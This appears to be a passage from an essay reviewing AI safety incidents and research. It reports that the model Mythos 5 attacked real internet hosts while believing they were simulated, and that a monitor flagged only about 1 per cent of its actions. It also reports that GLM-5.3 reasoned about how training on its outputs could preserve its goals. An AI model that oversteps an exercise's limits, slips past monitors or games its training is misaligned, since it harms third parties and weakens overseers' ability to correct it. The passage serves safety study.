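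Even so, a single plain statement that a host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route in every rerun. In 22 per cent of the reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So what it believed did affect its actions if the evidence was explicit enough.

A different model, used only for research inside Anthropic, stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, half of all runs would end within about 120 actions. If the chances weren't independent, some runs might never end, and Anthropic doesn't know which is the case. The model was much more likely to stop when it had a command that let it abandon a broken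 exercise without penalty. It then stopped every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. This is some evidence against a hidden goal, since a system pursuing access to other people's computers for its own reasons would have had little reason to use the command.

These cases only partly support Demski's point about controllers. They show that a system can do serious harm without planning a betrayal, but not that it can do so without planning at all, because Mythos 5 planned a long way ahead. They fit Shah's description better, since the models' hacking skills carried over to the real internet but their respect for the limits of the exercise did not.

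The incidents also make the distinction between deception and bias look less useful for monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, tested afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor can therefore miss an attack even when there is no evidence that the attacker meant to mislead it. The model was also more open when the researchers described the question as a private note, admitting possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

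The architecture behind this behaviour is still unknown. The model called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, Anthropic's tools for translating activations into words gave some indication that the model represented its surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as inconclusive because the tools can produce false descriptions. Even a reliable reading wouldn't show whether the model was comparing courses of action. In July, Anthropic had explained the attacks by saying that Claude thought its targets were part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

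Anthropic also did not find a single root cause, which supports the first doubt Shah attributed to the pessimists. It did find that newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain the improvement. The newer models did harm only after their output had correctly identified the exercise as simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

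### A model that reasons about its own training

The language model GLM-5.3 comes closer to what Demski feared from planners. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs. For instance, it might reason that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and take that into account when choosing what to do. They noticed this while reviewing transcripts from ordinary tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Nobody had asked the model to think about this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

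They call this *update-aware reasoning*. The system with 10 points now or 1,000 later would need it, because waiting makes sense only if the system expects training to change it for misbehaving. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. As Højmark and Newman point out, a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and *metagaming*, or reasoning about the test or the training set-up instead of the task. If so, it may have developed much as the weather network did. A model that learns to predict what will earn a reward has already partly learned to predict how the reward will change it, so no engineer would have had to add a planner.

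The transcripts are good evidence that GLM-5.3 can produce such reasoning unprompted. They are weaker evidence that it has a lasting objective of preserving its goals, since it might only be repeating an argument it picked up in training. They also do not establish that the model would have acted differently without the reasoning, since Mythos 5's behaviour stayed steady as the evidence changed. Finally, they do not show whether the network also weighs possible futures in its activations.

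Behavioural tests are unlikely to settle the question. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for update-aware reasoning throughout training, when it would be most worrying, not only in the finished model.
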